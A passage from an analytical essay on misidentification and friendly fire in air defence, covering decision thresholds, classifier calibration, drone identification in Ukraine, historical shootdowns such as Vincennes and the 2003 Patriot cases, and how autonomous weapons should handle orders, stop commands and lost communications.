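The formula also assumes that the shot will hit, that the crew gets one chance to decide and that somebody knows *p*. It leaves out the law as well. A crew that believed a track was probably an airliner could not justify firing by the number of people on the ship, because attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target. The formula works better for comparing settings that the law and the rules of engagement already allow. For example, changing from weapons tight to weapons free lowers the threshold, and a commander could ask what values of F and M would justify the change.

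US doctrine contains a related idea but not the formula. *Counterair Operations* asks planners of offensive missions to weigh the risk to friendly forces against the expected gains and to consider the risks of not acting.

Small risks add up across a force, as they do over many attacks. If a friendly aircraft flies past ten ships, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of firing at it by mistake, the chance that at least one fires is nearly 10 percent, though each captain sees only a 1 percent risk.

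### Where the probability goes wrong

A threshold is only useful if the estimate of *p* is about right, and there are several common ways for it to be wrong.

Position reports go out of date quickly. Soldiers walking at 4 kilometres an hour could be a kilometre from their last reported position after 15 minutes and 4.7 kilometres away after 70. The area that might contain them is 22 times as large after 70 minutes as after 15, because it grows with the square of the time. Even the river drone's 15-minute rule was too weak. It covered only reports from within 500 metres of the gun, so it would have excluded a patrol that had reported from a kilometre away 14 minutes earlier, even though the patrol could since have walked to within 100 metres of the gun.

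Errors can also be correlated, which limits how much a second classifier with the same error rates reduces false flags. If the crew fires only when both classifiers flag a track, and their mistakes are independent, about one in 200 of these shared flags is wrong. If the classifiers make the same mistakes, for instance because both react to the same unusual flight path, a third are still wrong. If half of the first classifier's false flags have a cause that also makes the second flag the track, about a fifth are wrong. The crew sees two systems agree in every case, so it cannot tell from the agreement alone how likely the flag is to be wrong.

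People have the same problem. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He doesn't explain why all three sources were wrong, but the intercepts may have led the snipers and the machine-gun team to expect an enemy.

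Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the final decision. But by his account, the inputs he had did not contradict one another, so the system would have needed information he lacked, such as the current position of every friendly soldier on the ridge.

Image classifiers also have difficulty when conditions differ from their training data. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian images may perform poorly in military use, and calls recognising military vehicles "a considerable challenge". It uses a new military dataset from a European defence project to examine whether developers still need large collections of military images.

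*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines a more basic problem in synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed images from radar echoes. A classifier that seems to recognise a vehicle may partly be recognising the ground around it. If every training image of an enemy launcher came from the same gravel field, the software might learn to associate gravel with launchers. It could then pass a test on more images from that field and still flag a friendly truck parked on gravel. Both studies use collected images, which can reveal this kind of weakness but not how often a classifier would err in combat.

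Classifiers can also be overconfident. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the tracks it rates 90 percent likely to be hostile, about 90 percent are. Developers often train with equal numbers of each class, which can be enough to make a classifier poorly calibrated in the field. For example, a classifier trained on half hostile and half friendly tracks might rate a track 99 percent likely to be hostile. If only 2 percent of tracks in the field are hostile, the correct figure is 67 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the true proportion of hostile tracks, but in a war it may change by the hour.

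No such correction exists for objects unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier may still label them with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, including the entropy-based method in *EOOD* (2025). Such a detector would let a classifier return "unknown", as a rule check can.

Low thresholds make these problems worse. To use the ship's threshold of 0.7 percent, a crew would have to distinguish a 0.5 percent chance of attack from a 1 percent chance, and testers would probably need a couple of thousand comparable cases to do that reliably.

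### Friendly drones over Ukraine

Ramos describes the sky as uncluttered and predictable compared with a city street, which makes it easier for sensors to tell objects apart. That may be true at high altitude, but close to the ground in Ukraine, soldiers on both sides regularly destroy their own side's drones.

Some Ukrainian troops say they sometimes shoot at any drone they see or jam every radio-controlled drone nearby, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Others cut the cables of fibre-optic drones, and one soldier said that everyone in his unit carries scissors for this. Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front. That is one manufacturer's judgement, and nobody seems to know how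 much equipment is lost this way.

Rozhkov nevertheless thinks the losses are justified. If something that looks like a drone is flying at you from less than 100 metres away, he says, it may be better to shoot it down. This is consistent with the threshold formula, since F is the loss of a replaceable machine and M may be the loss of the soldier's life. Troops seem to have less trouble with ground robots. The manufacturer DevDroid told Business Insider that mistakes had happened, but that it did not think soldiers deliberately fired on its machines out of confusion.

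Poor coordination seems to be a large part of the problem on the Russian side. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, citing The Moscow Times, reports that neighbouring units often fail to tell mobile fire groups about friendly flight paths, and that soldiers then pass off the wreckage as Ukrainian to claim a reward. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian outlet, so some caution is sensible, but the incentive it describes would matter in any army, because a reward for every wreck lets soldiers profit from shooting down their own side's drones.

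Ukrainian drone operators sometimes message neighbouring units with the time and direction of a flight. This is the simplest form of flight corridor, and it needs almost no resources. It works only if the message reaches everyone along the route who might shoot down the drone, jam it or cut its fibre-optic cable.

Both countries have also tried to give drones an identification signal. The Ukrainian group Aerorozvidka and the company Cossack Labs developed UA DroneID with support from the defence and digital ministries, according to Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. It launched in 2023, and its developers presented it at a defence exhibition in 2025. ITC.ua reports that the system adds to Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield, and that testers tried it in combat with attack drones. dev.ua describes the aim as a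 common standard for fleets of drones from different manufacturers.

In April 2025, the Russian state company Rostec (2025) announced tests of a drone transponder that weighs at most 90 grams. Rostec claims the transponder can identify a drone as friendly to an interrogator up to 100 kilometres away. The company planned a pilot batch for that year.

Most of these claims come from the developers or their government backers, and a successful trial does not show how many drones a system saves once thousands of units have to use it. Cost is another obstacle. *Friend or Foe*, a blog post by the vendor Luminochem, quotes the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington. He argues that fitting IFF to a cheap drone undermines its main advantage, which is that its owners can afford to lose it.

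Fibre-optic drones make identification harder still. They send no radio signal that an enemy could jam, and they now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Adding a radio transponder would give the enemy a signal to detect. It seems better for the ground station to receive the drone's position through the cable and share it over the network, although soldiers without network access would still see only an unidentified drone.

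Identification also does little good when the defence cannot act on it. In 2023 both armies relied on detectors and jammers with no built-in way to distinguish their own drones from the enemy's, according to DefenseMirror's *Drone Fratricide Witnessed Over Ukraine*. A jammer that covers a whole frequency band affects every drone using that band, even if the jammer's crew knows which drones are friendly.

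### Asking again or firing now

A crew that is unsure can often look again, send another IFF request or call a neighbouring unit. Suppose a classifier has flagged a two-seat aircraft as hostile, the flag has a 67 percent chance of being right, and a real attack would kill ten people on average. Firing at once has an expected loss of 0.33 × 2, or about 0.66 lives. A second, independent check with the same error rates would reduce this to about 0.07, most of it from the one real attacker in 100 that the check would wrongly clear.

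Waiting also gives a real attacker an extra chance *d* of getting through, which raises the expected loss by about 6.6·*d* lives. Asking again is therefore worthwhile as long as *d* is below about 9 percent.

For the ship that could lose all 300 people, the second check is useless even if it takes no time. A track the check cleared would still have a 2 percent chance of being hostile, which is above the 0.7 percent threshold, so the crew would fire whatever the check found. A very low threshold therefore causes more mistaken firings and gives the crew no reason to check for them. Better defences against a missed attacker reduce both problems, because they lower M, which raises the threshold.

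At close range, crews may have no time to ask whether a drone is friendly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers Rozhkov's 100 metres in under four seconds. *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, published by 112.ua, cites Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, who blames friendly fire by anti-drone crews partly on how little time they have to identify a target. He adds that pilots often hesitate over an unfamiliar aircraft. So the same crews may shoot down friendly drones and let hostile ones pass.

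The U.S. Army manual allows units to pass engagement authority down to lower levels, which speeds up the response but risks hitting friendly drones. It also favours early engagement, partly because destroying a drone over enemy forces or empty ground reduces the danger to friendly troops below. That is a good reason to fire early once the crew has identified a drone, but firing early can leave less time to identify it.

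Holding fire can be a fatal mistake. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) describes preliminary reports that the defenders of Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, may have mistaken an attacking drone for an American one returning to base. If so, their expectation of a friendly flight, which normally prevents friendly fire, kept them from firing on the attacker.

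Polish commanders weighed different risks when a Russian drone briefly entered their airspace. They considered the safety of civilians and did not shoot, and the drone flew back to Ukraine, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace*. They knew whose drone it was, so their *p* was presumably close to 1 for "Russian" but much lower for "about to attack Poland". A classifier that recognised the drone's model perfectly would have shown that it was Russian, but not whether it was about to attack.

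## Friendly fire by automated air defences: the record

Automated systems have helped air defence crews identify tracks since the 1980s, and official inquiries have published partial accounts of misidentifications. Most of the well-documented cases involve two American systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot is a land-based battery that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Both classify tracks using rules that engineers wrote, and both have modes in which they can fire without a person's approval.

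### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. The crew had reasons to fear an air attack. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian F-14 fighters at the airfield, and the year before, an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, whose crew never fired at it.

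The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's formal investigation, which used the ship's recordings. They show the airliner climbing steadily along a civil air route and transmitting a civil transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One of them had also read a military code that the crew associated with F-14s. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to read codes from the area around the airfield, and had picked up one from a military aircraft on the ground.

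Captain Will Rogers had authority to fire in self-defence. The ship sent several radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not use, and got no reply. He fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people aboard.

Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed. They blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment", in which crew members unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. Some later analysts have also cited a change of track numbers as a cause. The network had given the airliner a new number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the other aircraft's altitude.

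The investigators recommended no discipline for Rogers. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested showing aircraft altitude on the ship's large displays, because officers had to read it from a small screen. The Navy later funded research on how crews make decisions under stress.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat to his ship, so the mistake was avoidable even at the time. A program that held fire on any climbing aircraft transmitting a civil code would not have fired on the airliner either. But a navy that adopted this rule would have to accept the risk that an attacker could also climb and transmit a civil code.

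### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews in Kuwait were watching for ballistic missiles and for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was flying back from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when one battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) request and got no answer.

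The crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone and had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both men aboard the aircraft, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because their authors had tried to cover the many types in service around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It also found that:

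- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to relay messages through another battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the battery's IFF modes, which could have served as a second check.
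- The Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power without warning its crew.

According to *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had long worked on the system for the US Army, Patriot units responded by keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. Ten days later, on 2 April, a battery's display showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because Patriot radars close to one another were interfering. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, apparently as a preparation. The officer had not meant to order the battery to fire, but it was in automatic mode, so the system fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

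A 2005 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain successes and one probable. It also found that IFF had worked badly, that batteries had too little information from other units, and that the way crews operated the system did not suit the war. Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine missiles in about a month, alongside some 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly 4,500 for each missile. The task force called for more control by operators, with new software, displays and training to support it.

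In a third incident, on 24 March, an F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar, believing it was an enemy radar that had locked onto him. The missile damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Two decades later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, equipped with a newer version of Aegis, shot down a friendly F/A-18F in a similar mistake. She was the first ship of her class to complete a deep modernisation, which included her air defences, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. She was also the air defence command for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group, so her crew had primary responsibility for identifying what was in the sky.

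Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the carrier's aircraft struck Houthi targets, and the Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the planners expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This so surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, that he called his superiors to object.

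The ship had poor information about the aircraft around it. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours earlier that evening. A helicopter landing reduced the main radar's coverage, and both the IFF system and the early-warning aircraft's radar were malfunctioning, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch had also just changed. The new operators did not know about the IFF fault, The Washington Times (2025) reports, although the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have made it clear to them that the jets were friendly.

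The system accurately labelled the returning Super Hornets "unknown", because it could not identify them. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they judged the jets to be hostile and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A captain who believes that a missile is heading for several hundred sailors will fire on weak evidence, as the threshold formula predicts.

Hodges decided to fire. Within about a minute, the ship launched two SM-2 missiles at two different jets. The crew of the first jet watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it exploded. Janes quotes an early official assessment that one of them had minor injuries. The second missile passed about 100 feet from the other jet. The sailors had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

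Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An earlier order could hardly have saved the first jet, but it would have protected the third.

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". The last seems to mean that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also reported that Gettysburg and the carrier had operated together on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and that a shortage of tankers had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. Gettysburg's officers took no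 part in planning that night's strikes.

The Aviationist also says that no mechanical failures contributed, which seems inconsistent with the IFF and radar faults described in the same article. It may mean that the missiles and launchers worked properly. The faults removed the evidence that would have identified the jets as friendly, though they did not themselves launch any missiles. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece, claims that the ship's crew knew a critical system was not working and failed to report it.

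Afterwards the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units and commands. The Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell which deficiencies it corrected. Air Force Times reports that the captain was relieved in January 2025, while Station HYPO says he was not fired and left in a normal change of command.

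### The F-15Es lost over Kuwait, 2026

On 1 March 2026, the second day of the US war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), relaying an Associated Press report on the Army's investigation. Kuwaiti forces therefore had good reason to worry about missing another attack. At about seven the next morning, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait.

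CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US F-15s during active combat, which included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The statement did not name the weapon, and "air defences" could mean a ground-based missile battery or a fighter.

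Unofficial accounts suggest that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which one unnamed US official said a single pilot had launched three missiles, and another said this happened soon after several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace. A former US fighter pilot inferred from the crews' survival that the jets had been hit from behind, probably by small heat-seeking missiles.

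These accounts agree, but the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found the theory consistent with the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes an unverified video that seems to show the Hornet firing from close enough to see its target. Janes reports, only as a claim, Iranian pilots' account that their low-level raid on a base in Kuwait caused the confusion. The pilots have an obvious interest in saying so.

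No official has since publicly confirmed which weapon was used. The 5 October version of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still only repeats CENTCOM's report of friendly fire. Officials also have not said publicly what the Kuwaitis saw on their displays, who approved the shots or whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Kuwait's military mentioned "joint technical measures" after the shootdown but gave no details.

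It is unresolved whether automation played any part, so the case does not yet support a conclusion about automated air defences, and certainly not about AI. If a pilot launched the missiles one by one, a human probably decided to fire, though a false track or a mistaken order from the ground could have prompted the decision. If a ground battery fired after all, its settings would matter as much as Patriot's did in 2003.

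### Other cases, including shots at supposed drones

Drones have made mistakes of this kind more likely, because crews now have to look for small, slow targets among ordinary aircraft. In February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two SM-2 missiles at what turned out to be an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed (Sprenger, 2024, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*). Nobody was aboard the drone, so the loss from a hit would have been financial.

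On 28 September 2025, after a series of unexplained drone sightings at Danish airports, soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots at Denmark's Borris range fired 43 shots at a supposed drone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) describes evidence, found by the broadcaster TV2, that the target may have been a passenger plane. The military first said that the airliner had passed over at 2,800 metres about ten minutes before the shooting, and that the soldiers had fired at a different object, 150 to 200 metres up. After witnesses disputed the timing, the defence minister ordered a new report. According to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, the military now accepts that the soldiers fired earlier than it had reported, and that an airliner may have been passing at the time. There is no report of a hit. The accounts do not mention an automated weapon, so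 the misidentification seems to have been human.

In the most recent and least certain case, a Russian Su-35 fighter reportedly shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter on 1 October 2026, killing three people, after the fighter's crew mistook it for a Ukrainian drone. Censor.NET's *Russian Su-35 fighter jet shoots down Mi-8 helicopter near Voronezh* relies on Russian media, and the story began on Telegram channels. Centrum.cz's *Ruský Su-35 měl nad Voroněží zničit vlastní Mi-8* reports that the Russian newspaper Kommersant confirmed the crash site and the deaths but not the cause. It adds that the defence ministry has neither confirmed nor denied the account. The ministry claimed to have destroyed 646 drones across Russia that night.

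### Machine, settings, shared data and crew

The inquiries support a finer division of blame than machine versus crew. A machine error occurs when a part fails to work as designed. A settings error occurs when people choose a mode, code or criterion badly and the machine applies it correctly. Shared data can also be missing, late or wrong, and crews and commanders can misread a correct display or give a bad order.

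| Case | Machine | Settings | Shared data | Crew and command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988: 290 dead | No fault found, though altitude was hard to read | IFF equipment still aimed at the airfield | Reused track number (a later theory) | Reported a climb as a descent |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003: 2 dead | The Tornado's transponder, probably | Missile criteria too broad; one set of IFF codes not loaded | No direct link to headquarters | Trained to fire early and trust the system |
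| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003: 1 dead | False missile track | Automatic mode | False track passed to headquarters | "Ready" order that had the effect of "fire" |
| Gettysburg, 2024: 1 minor injury | IFF and radar faults | Not public | Link 16 failures | Expected no friendly jets; captain chose to fire |
| F-15Es, 2026: all 6 crew survived | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | One Kuwaiti pilot, according to unnamed officials |

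Each of the four cases with a known cause took more than one failure. The Tornado would probably have survived if its transponder had worked, if the criteria had been tighter, or if the Patriot crew had waited a little. Blaming the crew in such a case is accurate but not very useful, because it leaves the other faults uncorrected.

Settings deserve more attention than they usually get. Every Patriot battery with the same software applied the same broad criteria, so the error was more widespread than one tired operator misreading a display. Errors in settings are also the easiest to find in advance. Someone could have compared the criteria with a list of Iraq's missiles before the war, or asked what the launchers would do if an officer took them off standby in automatic mode.

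The record doesn't show that putting a person in charge is a reliable safeguard, or that removing one would be better. The crew of Vincennes misread correct data from their computer. In the Tornado case, the operators believed a computer that was wrong. (A later section covers experiments on over-reliance that bear on this.) On Gettysburg the system returned "unknown", as a careful designer would want, and the crew assumed they were seeing what they expected. Better software would have helped most in the Tornado case and better crew procedures on the two ships, while the F/A-18 case needed both.

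### How far the record applies to machine learning

The software in these engagements followed rules that engineers had written, and as far as the inquiries show, none depended on a classifier trained on examples. People were in charge, although the Patriot officer did not realise what his order would do. The cases are therefore relevant to machine-learning weapons only by analogy.

Parts of the analogy are strong. A learned classifier would also have received no reply from the Tornado's transponder and lacked the positions that Link 16 failed to deliver. It would have faced the same base-rate problem, with thousands of friendly flights for each Iraqi missile. Every copy of it would also have made the same mistakes.

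The analogy is weaker on how such systems fail and how investigators find the cause. A classifier trained on enough flight paths might have recognised a Tornado where the written criteria did not, but it might also fail on a path unlike any in its training data. The British board could read the missile criteria and conclude that they were too broad. If a neural network had made the same error, investigators could have rerun the engagement with different inputs, but they would have had no written criterion to read. Correcting the model might also have changed how it classified other tracks.

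The combat record contains no error rate, so nobody can use it to check whether the old rules set a low standard. Someone who favours learned classifiers could reasonably argue that they did, and may be right.

### Why there is no reliable rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of occasions on which a mistake was possible. Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 depends heavily on which occasions are counted. If the nine missile engagements and the two shootdowns were its only engagements, 18 percent of them hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 coalition sorties, the rate is about 0.005 percent. Neither figure is the chance that a battery would fire at a friendly aircraft it was tracking. Calculating that chance would require knowing how often batteries tracked friendly aircraft and correctly held fire. The Defense Science Board's task force thought such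 observations might number in the millions, but nobody had recorded them as successes.

The count of mistakes is also incomplete. CENTCOM's first announcement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down, according to Task & Purpose. The public learnt the official details of the near miss and the third target almost a year later. If both missiles had missed, there might have been no announcement. Friendly drones are cheap enough that armies may not investigate when they shoot one down.

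Because shootdowns are rare, even a perfect count of safe encounters would leave a wide margin of error in the estimated shootdown rate. If two independent shootdowns occur, the expected number could plausibly have been anything from about 0.2 to 7 (a 95 percent interval), a roughly thirtyfold range. And the two Patriot cases were probably not independent, since the batteries shared software, training and a poor IFF system.

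A related weakness of inquiries is that they mostly examine the nights when something went wrong. Link 16 and IFF had been failing in the Truman's group for weeks without a shootdown. To learn how much those faults raised the risk, investigators would have to compare the night of the shootdown with the nights when crews facing the same faults held their fire. Navies could collect much of the evidence from data their ships already record. A useful log would include each track that the system labelled "unknown" or "hostile" but that turned out to be friendly, and what the crew did about it.

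## Orders, human approval and lost communications

People approved most of the mistaken shots in the combat record, some of them within a minute. On the USS Gettysburg, somebody on a voice circuit asked the ship to stop, and the order to cease fire took almost five minutes. An autonomous weapon would work inside the same kind of command chain, but its designers have to spell out what a sailor learns from experience, such as who can order an attack or end one.

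### One attack, from nomination to impact

Planning for the attack at the river begins well before the drone takes off. In joint targeting doctrine that it has since revised, the Department of Defense (2018) describes targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. Part of the force nominates a target and explains how acting against it would produce an effect the commander wants. Here, an artillery analyst might nominate the gun because destroying it would let the convoy cross.

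According to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, the US Army's targeting manual gives commanders final approval over targeting and the acceptable level of risk. Their authority usually comes from someone above them. For example, the US Air Force's *Targeting* states that the commander of the whole joint force delegates operational authority to the air component commander.

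Suppose the brigade commander at the river has delegated attacks on artillery to a captain who runs the drones. The powers might then look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What the drone must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Nominate | The artillery analyst | Nothing, since a nomination is not permission |
| Approve | The brigade commander, or the captain within delegated limits | That the approval covers this target, area and time |
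| Launch | The operator | That a valid approval exists |
| Abort | All of the above except the analyst, and the patrol itself | That the call comes from a friendly unit |

The last row is deliberately the widest because a private in the patrol, who has no authority to order an attack on the gun, may be the only person who knows that the patrol is still there. Similarly, anyone who sees a danger on a military firing range can call a cease-fire. The drone should also obey a stop command without first calculating whether obedience is worthwhile, for the reasons shown by the off-switch game.

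A commander who delegates a decision keeps some of the responsibility for it. A brigade commander who delegates to a captain is still responsible for choosing a competent one and setting sensible limits, and would be even if the delegate were partly software.

### Whose order counts, and for how long

A drone needs a digital signature to check who sent an order, whereas a human operator can get some idea from a familiar voice on the radio. The signature shows that the sender held a particular secret key and that nobody altered the message on the way. A serial number or time stamp keeps an old order from taking effect twice.

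A valid signature does not prove that the right person was using the key. A lieutenant borrowing the captain's terminal would produce the same signature, and so would an enemy who had captured it. The captain could also sign an order to attack something in the town, where the brigade commander has delegated no authority. So the drone has to check authority separately from authenticity, and for that it needs an up-to-date list of who may order what.

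The drone should probably accept a stop order on weaker evidence than an attack order. A false attack order could kill the patrol, while a false stop order would leave the gun firing, the same result as if the drone broke down. The standard for stop orders still cannot be too low, because an enemy who could forge them could halt every drone in the force at once.

An approval also goes stale. Suppose that in each minute after the commander approves a strike, there is a 1 percent chance that somebody unexpected enters the target area. The chance that at least one such person has entered after *t* minutes is

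1 − 0.99^t

which is about 5 percent after five minutes, 18 percent after 20 and 45 percent after an hour. A commander willing to accept 5 percent should let the approval lapse after five minutes. In an empty stretch of sea where the chance is 0.1 percent a minute, the same commander could let it run for about 51. One standard expiry time for all missions would be too long in the first place or needlessly short in the second.

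Two valid orders can conflict. If the brigade commander orders the strike at 05:30 and the captain sends a message to hold at 05:38, the usual tie-breakers give different results, as they do with conflicting rules of engagement. Following the higher-ranking officer means carrying out the strike, while following the more recent or more restrictive order means holding.

Under US Navy Regulations, a sailor whose latest order contradicts an earlier one from a different superior must tell whoever gave the latest order about the conflict. If that person insists, the sailor obeys and then reports what happened to the first superior. This works because the person who gave the latest order may not have known about the earlier one. But it requires a conversation, and the drone has only an intermittent link. Jamming may even cause the 05:38 message to arrive before the 05:30 one, so the drone should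 go by the time each was sent.

Obeying the more restrictive order seems the best default for a drone that cannot ask for clarification, since the captain may be holding because he has learnt something about the patrol. But the commander should be able to override that default for a mission where delay is especially dangerous. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That is a reasonable aim, but designers still need a rule for which order the system should follow when two members of the chain disagree. The next section discusses authentic orders that are unlawful.

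### Detailed control and mission command

Under detailed control, a headquarters specifies the actions, and subordinates ask before changing them. This keeps units coordinated and makes mistakes easier to trace, but it depends on good communications. Under mission command, the commander states the task and the intent, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. If the plan stops fitting the situation, they are expected to depart from it to serve the intent. The US Army calls this disciplined initiative, and its approach descends from the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*.

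Mission command and autonomous weapons are partly answers to the same problem, since both let forces keep acting when headquarters cannot reach them. It is tempting to conclude that an army which trusts a cut-off lieutenant should trust a cut-off drone. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the lieutenant can do several things that the drone may not be able to do:

- He can recognise that the plan has failed, including in ways nobody listed.
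- He has a sense of what the commander would not want. Nobody has to tell him that flooding the valley would also silence the gun.
- He has trained with the commander, who has seen him make decisions and can guess how he will make the next one.

Testing could partly replace the third item. The commander would learn from it how the software behaves in situations like the test, but initiative matters most in situations nobody foresaw.

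A commander can give the drone some latitude without letting it choose new targets. Suppose the drone arrives and finds that the gun has moved 600 metres, that a second gun has opened fire nearby, and that a farmhouse stands next to the first gun. The commander could safely let it choose another route, delay its attack, pick a direction that spares the farmhouse, or give up. All of these change how the drone carries out an approved attack, or reduce the force it uses. Attacking the second gun would widen the set of things the drone can destroy, based on its interpretation of a sentence about a convoy, even though doing so would probably serve the commander's intent and a human pilot might do it.

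Horowitz describes a case where a machine would have more discretion than that. A future uncrewed fighter, approved after testing, enters an active war zone with authority to attack enemy bombers and launches missiles at bombers as it identifies them. Its discretion is still much narrower than mission command as officers understand it. The aircraft chooses which bombers to attack, but it does not decide that the mission's purpose now calls for attacking tankers instead.

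Today, a commander can let a machine choose its methods, and also individual targets if they have approved the class of target and the battlefield is simple enough. But a commander who lets a machine reinterpret the purpose of its mission has no good way to know what they have approved.

### The terminate-or-ask rule

Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or seek input from an operator. This requirement is part of the Department of Defense's general policy, which also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Senior reviewers must verify that the autonomous weapons they review meet it before development begins.

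The rule applies when a drone cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits. The drone must then terminate the engagement or, if it can reach its operator, ask for input. The rule does not require a working link, and losing the link does not trigger it. If the commander intended the drone to finish its attack through jamming, and the target is where it should be, the drone may continue. Horowitz's missile, which nobody can recall after launch, can comply as long as it finds its target or destroys itself within the intended time and area.

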